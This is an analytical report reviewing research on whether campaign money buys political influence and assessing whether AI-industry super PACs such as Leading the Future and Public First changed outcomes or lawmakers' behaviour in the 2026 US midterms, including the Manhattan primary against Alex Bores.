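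Ansolabehere and colleagues conclude that most political giving resembles charitable giving. People contribute because they care about politics, are excited by an election or know someone who asked. This fits the 21 million Americans who gave an average of about $115 in the 2000 elections, but it fits less well when two investors give $50 million to a super PAC that aims to shape the rules for their own industry.

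"Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?" surveyed nearly 40 articles on whether PAC contributions affect votes in Congress. About three quarters of the estimated effects were statistically insignificant or went in the wrong direction. The paper then tested the question using the US Chamber of Commerce's scores of how often House members voted with it between 1978 and 1994. Across different members, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs was associated with a change of at most two points on the 100-point scale, while a difference in party was associated with more than 30 points. When each member was compared only with the same member in other years, the effect of contributions disappeared. That comparison controls for a legislator's stable views, which are the main reason contributions and votes are correlated.

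But the method could miss real influence. Donors may give most to legislators whose support is in doubt and nothing to those already on their side. Contributions could then win votes and still show no correlation with them, or even a negative one. Votes are also public and legally sensitive. In *Money and Internal Influence in Congress*, Powell considers votes an unlikely place to find the effects of money, and finds that members who raise funds for colleagues gain leadership posts and support for their own bills.

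Some later studies have found effects on votes. In *Politics and Finance*, a review of research on how companies benefit from political connections, Akey, Gupta and Lewellen (2025) say that relatively few studies show a causal effect on votes. The exceptions mostly involve issues on which an industry had a lot at stake. One study found that contributions from the financial industry made members of Congress more likely to change their vote on repealing the Glass-Steagall Act, which had separated commercial from investment banking. Another compared the same legislators across votes and found that sugar industry contributions made them more likely to protect sugar subsidies. A vote on preempting state AI laws is more like these votes than like a vote on the average bill in the Chamber's score.

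### Access and committee seats

The best evidence that donors get access comes from an experiment. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Kalla and Broockman worked with CREDO Action, a liberal group seeking support for a bill to ban a chemical. In the summer of 2013, the group asked the offices of 191 House members, all from one party, for meetings with local CREDO members. Everyone due to attend had given to political campaigns. The researchers sorted the offices into groups of three similar ones. In each group, one office chosen at random received an email describing the visitors as donors, and the other two received an email describing them as constituents.

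Of the offices told they were dealing with donors, 12.5% arranged a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with 2.4% of the others. Because the experimenters assigned the descriptions at random, shared beliefs cannot explain the difference. But these percentages represent only about eight of 64 offices and three of 127, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Donors mainly got to see more senior people. They were no more likely to get a meeting of some kind, which 51.6% of the offices told about donors arranged, compared with 56.7% of the others.

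The experiment provides little evidence about policy. Only nine legislators signed on to the bill during the study, and the same share did so in both groups.

The finding probably applies to super PAC donors too. The emails named no one, gave no amounts and did not claim that the visitors had given to that particular member. In a summary for the Scholars Strategy Network, Kalla and Broockman argue that if ordinary donors get extra access this easily, big donors must get it far more readily. That is plausible but untested. By contrast, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, sent freedom of information requests to local governments in five states and found no evidence that donors had greater access. But governments are legally required to answer such requests, while a congressional office can choose whom to meet.

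Companies give as if access were worth paying for. In *Money in Exile*, Powell and Grimmer (2016) studied members of Congress who were forced off committees because their party had lost many seats in an election. Industries that the committees oversee cut their contributions to these members and gave instead to the committees' new members from the other party. Partisan donors gave more to the members who had been forced off, according to an earlier summary by Powell (2014).

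The industries were evidently giving because of the members' committee positions, since the departing members had not changed their views and their replacements came from the other party. Similarly, an AI investor who gives to whoever chairs the relevant committee probably wants access, while one who keeps giving to an ally who has no power probably shares that ally's politics. The study measures what donors hoped to get, but it does not show that the new committee members changed any policy in return.

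### What share prices suggest

If contributions buy valuable favours, a company's shares should rise when a candidate it has funded wins. But strong companies are better at backing winners, which makes such a rise hard to interpret. Researchers addressed this problem in two studies of close elections, but the results differ.

Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Spenkuch used nearly 150,000 contributions from corporate PACs in 18,744 races between 1980 and 2010. They focused on races within five points of a tie. A victory for a company's candidate raised its share price by 0.05% on average, which could easily be chance. Changes in the betting odds during 119 Senate races produced a similar result. In a summary for the Cato Institute, they say the data rule out an average benefit above 0.3% of a company's value.

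*Valuing Changes in Political Networks* (Akey 2015) looked only at close special elections. Companies that had backed the winner had share returns 3% higher than those that had backed the loser. An earlier draft (Akey 2013) gives a range of 1.7% to 6.8%. It explains that in a regular election, hundreds of races finish on the same night and control of Congress may change, so it is hard to attribute a movement in a company's share price to one seat. The draft also reports that companies lost $1.9 billion in sales in the year after losing a connection to the Senate Appropriations Committee.

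The larger study is the better guide to the effect of an ordinary contribution. A busy election night makes an estimate less precise, but Fowler and his colleagues could still rule out an effect one tenth the size of Akey's. Akey may have found a real effect involving special elections or powerful committees, but he treats contributions as a sign of a wider relationship, not as the only cause, because companies in his sample spent $19 on lobbying for every dollar they gave to a sitting member.

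Neither result transfers easily to AI super PACs. Both studies measure contributions to candidates, which the law limits, and the median company in the larger study spent $3,750 per election cycle. Fowler and his colleagues found no benefit before or after *Citizens United*, but their data end in 2010, the year of the ruling, and so include almost none of the super PAC era. The benefit could also be large even under an upper limit of 0.3%, which is $3 billion for a company worth $1 trillion. The most powerful legislators rarely face close elections, so tests based on those elections include few of them.

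Research on larger gifts is less conclusive. *Campaign Finance Regulations and the Return on Investment from Contributions*, by Ansolabehere and other colleagues, examined rulings that affected hundreds of millions of dollars in corporate giving and found no apparent effect on the share prices of the affected companies. Studies of share prices around *Citizens United* disagree. Akey and colleagues report that one study found gains for politically active companies, others found losses, and another found no clear change.

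### Super PACs and money that nobody sees

A super PAC can also affect policy by changing who holds office. Higher-spending candidates often win, but good candidates also find it easier to raise money. To separate these effects, Levitt (1994), in *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending*, studied races in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once. If a candidate spent more the second time and did better, the gain could not come from greater personal appeal or a friendlier district. Levitt found that spending had an extremely small effect for both incumbents and challengers.

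Levitt's finding covers candidates' own spending in House elections, mostly between two parties. It may not apply to primaries, where voters cannot choose by party label and often know little about the candidates. J-PAL's *Does Campaign Spending Work in the United States?* describes experiments in which Alan Gerber sent campaign mail to randomly chosen households or areas. Mail from incumbents had no effect on their vote in general elections, but in a congressional primary it increased the incumbent's margin by an average of 2.7% in the wards that received it. Contrary to Levitt, Gerber also found that spending by challengers worked. A super PAC that spends heavily in primaries could therefore get much more for its money than Levitt's result implies.

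Newer research suggests that recorded contributions understate what large donors do for politicians. *Unobserved Contributions and Political Influence* (Battaglini, Leone Sciabolazza and colleagues, 2024) studies the 1,000 biggest donors in each election cycle from 2008 to 2018, 278 of whom died. Because a donor's death is unrelated to a candidate's prospects, later changes in the candidate's results can be attributed to losing the donor. When a donor died, the chance that a House candidate they had given to would win later elections fell by about 2.8 percentage points on average, and by more in close races. The size of the donor's own contributions did not explain the drop, which was larger when the donor was prominent. Other people's contributions and spending by outside groups also changed. Deaths of people who lived in the candidate's state or had similar economic interests, but had never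 given to the candidate, had no significant effect.

Losing a top donor also moved legislators closer to their party's line and led them to concentrate on fewer subjects. About half had sponsored bills with provisions relevant to one of the donor's companies, and roughly three quarters of those legislators stopped after the death. Some would have moved on to other subjects anyway, so the deaths may explain only part of that change. But the shift towards the party line suggests that big donors had been drawing legislators towards other concerns. Adding up the AI donors' cheques could therefore miss much of their influence, including what comes from bringing in other donors.

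Money can also have an effect without anyone spending it. Battaglini and colleagues describe a theory by Chamon and Kaplan in which a rich group gets its way by threatening to fund a politician's opponent. If the threat works, the group keeps its money and no contribution appears in the records. Kalla and Broockman compare researchers who count only money spent to police who conclude that guns hardly matter in robberies because robbers rarely fire them. None of the studies of contributions and votes can rule out this kind of deterrence. Testing for it requires comparing legislators who had reason to fear the spending with similar legislators who did not.

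### Decisions by a president

Research on Congress is a poor guide to presidential decisions because a president can act alone and quickly, and can single out one company. The closest evidence comes from Trump's first term, when companies could apply for exemptions from his tariffs on Chinese goods. *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (Fotak, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines 7,015 applications, of which the Office of the US Trade Representative approved 1,022, or 14.6%. It uses contributions from the 2016 elections, at least two years before the tariffs, to rule out donations made in response to them.

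An increase of one standard deviation in a company's contributions to Republicans raised its chance of getting a tariff exemption by 3.9 percentage points, and the same increase in contributions to Democrats lowered it by 3.4 points. BNN Bloomberg's *Donations improved odds of avoiding Trump tariffs, study finds* (2024) puts the Republican increase at $35,000. The results held when the researchers allowed for differences between states, left out particular industries or took account of the jobs at stake.

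This evidence is comparative, and the penalty for Democratic donors strengthens it. If contributions only helped companies explain their case to officials, giving to Democrats should not have hurt their chances. But most approvals did not depend on political connections. Fotak and colleagues estimate that about 928 applications would have succeeded without them, 94 fewer than did. The 94 is a net figure, because connections won some exemptions and cost others. A successful donor would therefore probably have won an exemption without contributing, even though the process favoured donors.

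The researchers also found no link between contributions and approvals in a separate process for steel and aluminium tariffs. The Commerce Department ran that process with oversight from an inspector general, while the process for Chinese goods had no effective outside oversight. Both took place under the same president. The Commerce Department also handles licences for chip exports, so the steel result may be the better precedent for AI if officials follow the normal procedure. If the president makes a deal with a company himself, the China tariffs may be a closer match.

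In another Cato Institute brief, the tariff researchers caution that their findings cover only one administration. Because it was Trump's first, the findings are more relevant to his second. But the researchers measured ordinary contributions to candidates, and a $1 million inaugural gift might work differently. Many AI decisions also lack a comparison group. An order that blocks state AI laws benefits companies whether or not they gave to Trump, so comparing donors with non-donors would not show whether the donations had any influence.

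Access to a president seems valuable. Brown and Huang's *All the President's Friends* used White House visitor records from 2009 to 2015 and found that companies' shares rose around their executives' meetings with senior officials. The companies later received more government contracts and were more likely to get relief from regulation. But the meetings weren't randomly assigned, and a company already in favour may get one more easily. The study also measured meetings rather than donations, so a claim that an AI donor influenced policy would need separate evidence that the donation secured a meeting and that the meeting changed the decision.

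## Checking whether the money changed who won

AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) takes that total from Tech Influence Watch, Molly White's tracker at Citation Needed. Spending on a race doesn't prove that the money changed who won, and most of these races were for safe seats.

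By late October, Leading the Future and Public First had spent $50.7 million on primaries and $8.5 million on the general election, according to The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026). The largest sum by far went to one primary in Manhattan.

### New York's 12th District

Alex Bores, a state assemblyman and former Palantir employee, co-sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. In October 2025 he entered the Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler, who was retiring from the House. Democrats outnumber Republicans in the district by more than six to one, so the winner of the primary on 23 June 2026 was almost certain to win the seat.

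Leading the Future opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for a stricter RAISE Act than the version Governor Kathy Hochul signed, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). Leading the Future supports the final law. In an early advertisement, it warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation", according to KERA News' *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026).

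Public First's Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy, responded with advertisements about who was paying for the attacks. In one quoted by NBC News, the narrator says, "Right-wing billionaires think they can buy this congressional seat." The advertisement also ties those billionaires to immigration raids. Neither side focused much on how AI works or what it might do.

Employees of AI companies also gave to Bores directly. By early June, Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* had counted $186,000 from people at Anthropic and $57,500 from people at OpenAI, whose president was helping to fund the campaign against him.

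According to City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026), Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another assemblyman, with 35% of the vote to Lasher's 39%. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of John F. Kennedy, came third with 11%.

### Reconciling the New York totals

Published totals for the race range from $21.3 million to more than $40 million, mainly because they cover different groups. The highest is Sataua's figure for all outside money. *Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic primary for Manhattan U.S. House seat* (Campbell and Wuthmann, 2026) puts the same spending at more than $39 million. That includes $10 million from former mayor Michael Bloomberg, who funded a super PAC for Lasher, his former aide. Subtracting Bloomberg's money leaves the $29 million that KERA News attributes to AI and tech groups.

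*Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports $19 million in spending for Bores and $8 million against him. The $19 million includes spending by committees other than Public First. You Can Push Back, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, spent $3.3 million, and a smaller group, Dream NYC, had spent $0.6 million by early June. Adding these amounts to Sataua's figure of $15 million for Public First gives $18.9 million.

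| Source | Groups counted | For Bores | Against Bores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sledge | The two networks | $13.1 million, by subtraction | $8.2 million | $21.3 million |
| Sataua | The two networks | About $15 million | $8.1 million | About $23 million |
| City & State, citing Politico | The two networks and Larsen's super PAC | About $18 million | About $8 million | About $26 million |
| Rogelberg | Leading the Future and all the pro-safety groups | $19 million | $8 million | $27 million |
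| KERA News | AI and tech groups | No split given | No split given | More than $29 million |
| Campbell and Wuthmann | All outside groups | No split given | No split given | More than $39 million |
| Sataua | All outside groups | No split given | No split given | More than $40 million |

The first two rows cover the same networks but differ by almost $2 million. Transformer's figure for spending against Bores, $8.16 million, agrees with Sataua's, so the gap is probably in the spending for him. The gap would close if Dream NYC had spent about $1.9 million by primary day and Sataua counted it as part of Public First. Anyone can check this by filtering Jobs and Democracy's Schedule E for Bores and adding up the entries. On either figure, Public First spent at least 60% more on Bores than Leading the Future spent against him.

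That advantage came late. Leading the Future had already spent $1.1 million on attacks when Public First entered with $450,000 in February, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). On 10 June, Think Big, Leading the Future's Democratic arm, reported to the FEC that it had spent $6.46 million on the race so far (*24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures*, 2026). Jobs and Democracy reported $3.90 million the same day. Public First must therefore have spent most of its money, between $9 million and $11 million, in the last two weeks. Think Big spent about $1.7 million in the same period.

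### Why Bores lost

Lasher had several advantages that had nothing to do with AI. Nadler endorsed him on 9 February, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D), George Conway (D), Jack Schlossberg*. So did Hochul, for whom he had also worked. Lasher represented the Upper West Side, Nadler's home area, and Rogelberg reports that he was expected to win. Bloomberg's $10 million also nearly cancelled Bores's advantage in outside money. About $18 million went to attacking Bores or helping Lasher, and about $19 million went to helping Bores.

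The attacks could still have decided the race. Bores lost to Lasher by four points, so he would have tied if two in every hundred voters had switched from Lasher to him, and $8 million of advertising might have changed that many votes. Finding out would require comparing voters who saw the advertisements with similar voters who did not. The claim that Leading the Future defeated Bores therefore rates as "timing only."

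Some of Bores's allies believe the attacks helped him. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). This claim also rests only on timing, which fits it to some extent. Ballotpedia lists Bores among the four leading candidates by April, before most of the money supporting him had arrived. But little-known candidates often rise as they campaign, and Bores was also raising his own money and getting press coverage.

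Even if the attacks cost Bores the seat, Leading the Future gained little on policy. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech he told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". If the group aimed to keep a supporter of AI regulation out of Congress, the result is evidence that its spending did not work.

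### The other primaries

By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries, one had lost and two had yet to face voters, according to CNBC. Public First had entered 11 races and lost only the one in New York.

Money may do more in primaries than in general elections, but it did not reliably produce wins for two similar candidates in Illinois. Think Big spent $1.43 million on Jesse Jackson Jr. and $1.14 million on Melissa Bean, both former House members attempting comebacks in open Democratic seats around Chicago. NBC News reports that the advertisements for both praised their records in Congress, including their votes for the Affordable Care Act. Bean won her March primary and Jackson lost his, according to Transformer's list of results. The money may have helped both candidates, though not enough for Jackson to win, and two candidates are too few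 to measure an effect.

American Mission, the Republican arm of Leading the Future, spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for Chris Gober, who won the nomination for an open seat in Texas. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the advertisement called him a "MAGA warrior" and did not explicitly mention AI.

Adam Kovacevich, who runs the tech industry group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that AI super PACs mostly support incumbents, who nearly always win. The only evidence that the money won any of these primaries is that the victories came after the spending. Bean and Gober are the more plausible cases because they ran for open seats.

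### Contested races in November

The networks' record was much worse in the contested races of 3 November. The table combines Sataua's figures with those in White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, for the contested races in which they list money from either network. The vote shares for Montana and North Carolina are incomplete counts from the morning after the election.

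| Race | AI money | Network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.80 million for Darline Graham (R) | Leading the Future | Graham lost to Annie Andrews (D), 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Montana's 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Leading the Future | Flint lost to Sam Forstag (D), 45.7% to 51.5% |
| North Carolina's 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in her primary | Leading the Future | Buckhout lost to Don Davis (D), 46.8% to 50.1% |
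| Florida's 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | Leading the Future | Moskowitz won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Florida's 25th District | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Public First | Singer lost to Moskowitz |
| Nebraska Senate | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Public First | Ricketts beat Dan Osborn (independent), 50.3% to 43.7% |
| Colorado's 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Public First | Evans lost to Manny Rutinel (D) |
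| Alabama's 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in his primary | Public First | Marques lost to Shomari Figures (D) |

The AI industry spent more on South Carolina's race than on any other contested general election. American Mission and Building the Future, the network's pro-data-centre super PAC, paid for the campaign. White puts their spending at nearly $4.1 million and Sataua, using White's tracker, at $4.8 million. The lower figure is probably an earlier one. Both include money from Graham's primary runoff. Andrews called Graham "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points. The spending did not win Graham the seat, though it may have narrowed or widened the margin of defeat.

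In Florida's 25th District, both networks crossed the usual party lines. Leading the Future supported the Democrat, Moskowitz, and Public First supported his Republican opponent. Public First spent more than three times as much as Leading the Future, but its candidate lost by five points. Moskowitz was the incumbent in a good year for Democrats, so his victory is weak evidence that Leading the Future's spending changed the result.

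Public First's best case is Colorado, where it spent $600,000 against a sitting Republican who then lost. Larsen's group You Can Push Back had also spent $977,000 to help Rutinel win his primary. The loss followed the spending, but that doesn't show the spending caused it, because Democrats unseated Republicans in many places that year. Public First has an even weaker case in Nebraska, where its money went to the primary and the cryptocurrency super PAC Fairshake spent $13.5 million against Osborn, about 50 times what Public First spent on Ricketts.

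Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group outside both networks, did no better with Republicans. It spent just over $1 million supporting Mike Rogers in Michigan's Senate race, $810,000 supporting Susan Collins in Maine and $171,000 supporting Ashley Hinson in Iowa, and all three lost. Guardrails Alliance, the tech workers' super PAC, spent $612,000 against Buckhout in North Carolina. Buckhout lost, but Davis was already the incumbent, and a loss that followed the spending doesn't show that the spending caused it.

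### How safe seats inflate a win rate

A super PAC can raise its win rate by backing likely winners, without changing the outcome of any race. Fairshake told an industry newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races in 2026, or 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, grouped the races by how close they were expected to be, using a count that differs slightly from Fairshake's.

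| Fairshake's races in 2026 | Won | Total | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its candidate was a clear or likely favourite | 74 | 74 | 100% |
| Contested | 10 | 18 | 56% |
| All | 84 | 92 | 91% |

If Fairshake had lost all 18 contested races, its overall win rate would still have been 80%. If each of the 18 had been a coin toss, it would have won ten or more about 41% of the time. A group with no effect could therefore easily have matched Fairshake's record of 10 wins in those 18 races. Fairshake may still have had an effect, because its candidates might have won only seven without the money.

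About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million backed candidates who lost, and in November it lost three of its four contested general-election races. One of these was the Ohio Senate race, where the crypto industry spent $64 million to defeat Sherrod Brown.

The AI networks' records are harder to divide by how close the races were because CNBC did not rate the primaries that way. But their primary results can be compared with the contested November races above. Leading the Future's primary record here includes its campaign against Bores as a success.

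| Network | Primaries decided by early July | Contested November races | Money on the losing side in those November races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 26 of 27 (96%) | 1 of 4 (25%) | $5.9 million of $6.2 million |
| Public First | 10 of 11 (91%) | 2 of 4 (50%) | $1.8 million of $2.7 million |

Four races are too few to tell the two networks apart. Someone who called four coin tosses would get one or none right 31% of the time. The result also depends on which races count as contested. White's *Election results* uses the label for races that raters call a toss-up or leaning to one side, and its list leaves out Florida's 25th. Without that race, Leading the Future won none of three and Public First won two of three. The last column also includes money spent in primaries on candidates who won there but lost in November, such as Leading the Future's spending on Buckhout.

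The networks mostly avoided contested general elections. In late October, Sledge calculated that only 5% of their direct spending, about $3 million of the $59.2 million spent by then, had gone to those races. That was too little to have changed many results in November.

Some headlines about the industry's losses also combine AI with cryptocurrency. The morning after the election, White reported that the two industries had put $74.7 million into the losing side of 12 contested races and $28.3 million into the winning side. Most of the losing money was the $64 million from crypto groups in Ohio, so the comparison is weak evidence about AI super PACs.

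### The swing to the Democrats

Democrats won control of Congress, and party explains the November results better than AI money does. AI groups helped ten Republicans in the contested races White and Sataua describe: the six in the table of contested November races whom a network supported, the three whom Alliance for a Better Future backed, and Roger Marshall in Kansas. Nine of them lost, while the two Democrats the groups helped, Moskowitz and Rutinel, both won. Predicting that every Republican would lose and every Democrat would win would have been right for 11 of these 12 candidates, compared with three for predicting that every AI-backed candidate would win.

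The swing was also large enough to account for most of the defeats. In New Hampshire, the Democratic share of the House vote rose by 4.9 points from the previous election and the Republican share fell by about 6, so the margin moved nearly 11 points toward the Democrats. In New York, it moved between nine and ten points. Flint, Singer, Buckhout and Graham all lost by less than six points. A ten-point shift would turn a Republican's four-point win in a neutral year into a loss of about six points.

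This comparison is only rough evidence, since two northeastern states are an imperfect guide to Montana or Florida. It fits South Carolina least well. A Republican there would normally start with a large enough lead to survive a ten-point shift, so something else probably contributed to Graham's defeat.

### Anger at data centres

Opposition to data centres could be part of that explanation. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the day of the midterms. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) argues that anger over data centres helped Democrats in key races.

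The ballot measures are strong evidence of what voters in those places thought of data centres, but weaker evidence of why people chose a candidate. Measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised, and a voter can reject a local project while voting for a Republican senator who supports the industry.

Poll results differ on how much AI mattered to voters. Before the summer, Rogelberg reports, Blue Rose Research found that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters, although it had risen faster than any other. In July, Axios judged that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone. But by November, 56% of voters in a *Wall Street Journal* poll called data centres a key issue in their vote for Congress, according to *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, an opinion piece by two campaigners in *In These Times*. Concern may have grown over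 those months, and people may also care more about a data centre that raises their electricity bill than about AI in general.

If voters directed that anger at Graham because of who funded her, the industry's money could have lost her votes. Kansas offers a partial check. AI groups spent only $81,000 on Marshall there, and he lost another normally Republican Senate seat, so a Republican could lose such a seat without millions from the AI industry. Marshall's defeat does not rule out a backlash in South Carolina, and data centres may have hurt him as well. A better test would compare vote shifts in places with a proposed data centre to those in similar places without one in the same state. Until someone does this, the claim that AI money made Graham lose the seat rests only on timing.

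In These Times reports that about half of all incumbents who took money from Palantir lost. That figure needs a comparison with similar incumbents who didn't take the money. If most of the recipients were Republicans in competitive seats, many would have lost whoever funded them. The article's more useful example is Jimmy Gomez, a pro-tech California Democrat who lost to a progressive opponent. A national swing to the Democrats cannot explain his loss, so hostility to tech is a more plausible cause, alongside other disagreements within the party.

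### What the networks made of the results

Stan reports that Public First called the November results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". That fairly describes South Carolina, but it omits that Public First's own candidates lost in Florida and Alabama and that its largest investment by far had failed in Manhattan. Public First also did not spend large sums against Graham or Flint, so it did not necessarily cause Leading the Future's defeat.

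When Axios asked about Bores's loss, Leading the Future's co-leader Josh Vlasto did not claim credit, although the group had wanted that result. He said it would keep backing candidates who support a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails." Calvin took this as a sign that the group knew it had not caused the loss, but it could equally have been avoiding a quarrel with Lasher. In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

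The network put about $10 million into the general election, mostly in safe seats, and ended the campaign with just over $20 million unspent. Sledge suggests that it may have aimed to gain a few friends in Congress who could block regulation. A super PAC with that aim can succeed without changing who wins, as long as the winners remember who helped them and other members notice what happened to Bores.

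## Checking whether the threat of spending changed lawmakers' behaviour

Leading the Future lost most of its contested races in November 2026, but it could still influence Congress if members avoid regulating AI for fear of becoming its next target. This kind of deterrence works in four steps. A group raises a large fund and publicises its size. It spends heavily against one prominent opponent, who loses. Other lawmakers conclude that the group caused the defeat, whether or not it did. Some of them then drop a bill, weaken it or change their vote without the group spending anything against them.

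In The Verge's *Meta created its own super PAC to politically kneecap its AI rivals*, Sacha Haworth of the nonprofit Tech Oversight Project says lawmakers fear that a tech company will "give hundreds of millions of dollars to help your opponent win", but do not fear advertisements praising Facebook.

The threat of spending can influence many more lawmakers than Leading the Future could afford to campaign against. The group spent about $8 million against Bores, so the $76 million it raised from outside donors would pay for nine such campaigns, but a hundred members of Congress could each worry about being one of the nine targets.

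### Fairshake and Sherrod Brown

Leading the Future hoped to repeat the success of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC. In 2024, according to Fortune (2025), Fairshake spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary and helped unseat Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator sceptical of crypto. Fairshake immediately claimed credit for Brown's defeat in a statement that White quotes: "Thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate."

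The industry then won two important votes. In July 2025, Trump signed the GENIUS Act, which regulates digital tokens pegged to the dollar, as CryptoSlate reports. The same month, the House passed the CLARITY Act, a broader bill on regulating digital assets. As members prepared for that vote, Fairshake announced it had raised $140 million. An affiliated nonprofit called the bill "the most important vote members will take this Congress", according to cryptonewz's *Crypto-Funded Super PAC Fairshake Raises $140M Ahead of Midterm Elections*. The groups evidently wanted members to think of the money when they voted.

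However, the House had already passed a similar bill, FIT21, in May 2024, six months before Brown lost. Diehl's *Every Democrat Who Enabled Trump's Crypto Corruption* records that some Democrats voted for it. Brown's defeat cannot explain those votes, but fear of Fairshake still could. Porter had already lost in March, and *Fairshake*, a trade-press profile, describes the group using its huge fund to press its case in Congress that year.

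Brown's defeat could also have helped the industry without frightening other lawmakers, because he chaired the Senate Banking Committee, which handles crypto bills. The 2024 elections also gave Republicans control of both chambers and the White House, and LPE Project says Trump was short of cash that year and badly needed the industry's money. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the GENIUS Act also needed Democratic votes. Deterrence therefore matters most as an explanation for any Democrats who changed their position.

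Ferguson and colleagues, in a working paper for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, examined what predicted votes for the GENIUS Act. Each extra $1,000 from crypto interests raised the odds of a yes vote by 0.2%. For a legislator with an even chance of voting yes, $100,000 would raise that chance to about 55%. The odds also rose by 7.4% for every 1% increase in households earning over $200,000, and conservative Democrats were more likely to vote yes than other Democrats.

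These results are evidence that contributions and votes were correlated, although donors may have chosen legislators who already agreed with them. They don't test whether the threat of spending changed votes, because a senator who voted yes out of fear might have received no crypto money.

Some lawmakers seem to have expected rewards. Axios' *GOP to crypto* (2026) reports that in May 2026, Republicans who had promoted crypto bills were furious that Fairshake had not yet said which races it would enter. NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms* reports that Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego, Democratic senators the industry had supported in 2024, voted for major crypto legislation. Both were in the House when it passed FIT21, so their votes on that bill would show whether they had changed their position.

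Fairshake may also owe part of its reputation to the American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC). Semafor's *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?* found that AIPAC, its employees or its super PAC also put money into 61 of the 65 congressional races Fairshake entered in 2024. But lawmakers can still fear a group because of victories it did not cause, if they believe it caused them.

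The claim that Brown's defeat caused the 2025 votes therefore rates as "timing only". Brown's return to the Senate in 2026, despite $64 million in crypto spending against him, weakens any future threat of such spending. White argues that much of the crypto groups' leverage came from lawmakers' fear of them. Spending against a party can also antagonize it. Noosphere's *The Crypto Industry's Big Election Spending Highlights Political Risk of Super PACs* warned in March 2026 that a Democratic House would be far less likely to help an industry that had spent millions to defeat Democrats.

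### What lawmakers said about AI super PACs

No lawmaker appears to have publicly acknowledged dropping or softening a bill because of an AI super PAC. Those who have discussed the money mostly say they will carry on. State representatives Monique Priestley, a Vermont Democrat, and Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, issued a joint statement in September 2025, weeks after Leading the Future and two super PACs funded by Meta launched. They promised to keep advancing "practical standards" for AI (Jenkins, 2025, *Lawmakers face mounting tech opposition over AI rules*).

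In Daily Journal's *Tech lobbying surge may signal momentum for AI rules* (2026), the California Democrat Rebecca Bauer-Kahan sees the millions the industry is spending as a sign that lawmakers have become better at regulating it. The Republican senator Josh Hawley urged his party to refuse AI super PAC money, saying it comes with strings attached, according to AI Directory's summary of his Financial Times interview.

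These statements are weak evidence that the threat failed, because lawmakers have a reason to publicize standing firm and to keep quiet about giving way.

Bores made opposite claims before and after he lost. In April 2026 he said that if he lost, "that intimidation they're trying on Congress will be successful" (Riccardi, 2026, *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI*). After he lost, he said the donors had "learned just how ready people are to push back", according to NPR's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026). Both statements were useful to him when he made them. Brad Carson of Public First told NOTUS that his group wanted to reassure candidates that the "Death Star" would not destroy them for engaging with AI policy. This suggests he thought some candidates were afraid, but he named none, and he was raising money to protect them.

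The evidence that state lawmakers feared the White House is much better. Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) reports that this fear was deterring AI safety bills in Republican states. Fifty Republican state lawmakers complained to Trump about officials pressing legislators to abandon such bills. In Utah, Fiefia's bill died after the White House called it "unfixable" in a letter. Anyone who blames super PACs for a bill's failure in a Republican state therefore has to rule out White House pressure first.

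Lawmakers may have concluded from the Manhattan race that it is safe to support an AI law but dangerous to lead the campaign for one. Lasher had co-sponsored Bores's AI law, but the industry did not target him in the same way as Bores, who had written the bill and pushed for a stricter version. If so, the threat of spending would affect who agrees to write strict bills more than how members vote.

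### Counting bills before and after August 2025

The number of state AI bills shows no sign of a broad retreat by lawmakers. Jenkins reported in September 2025 that MultiState, a government affairs firm, had tracked nearly 1,100 that year. Riccardi reported more than 1,000 proposals by mid-April 2026. These figures do not show an increase either, because most legislatures do much of their work early in the year and the two counts may use different definitions.

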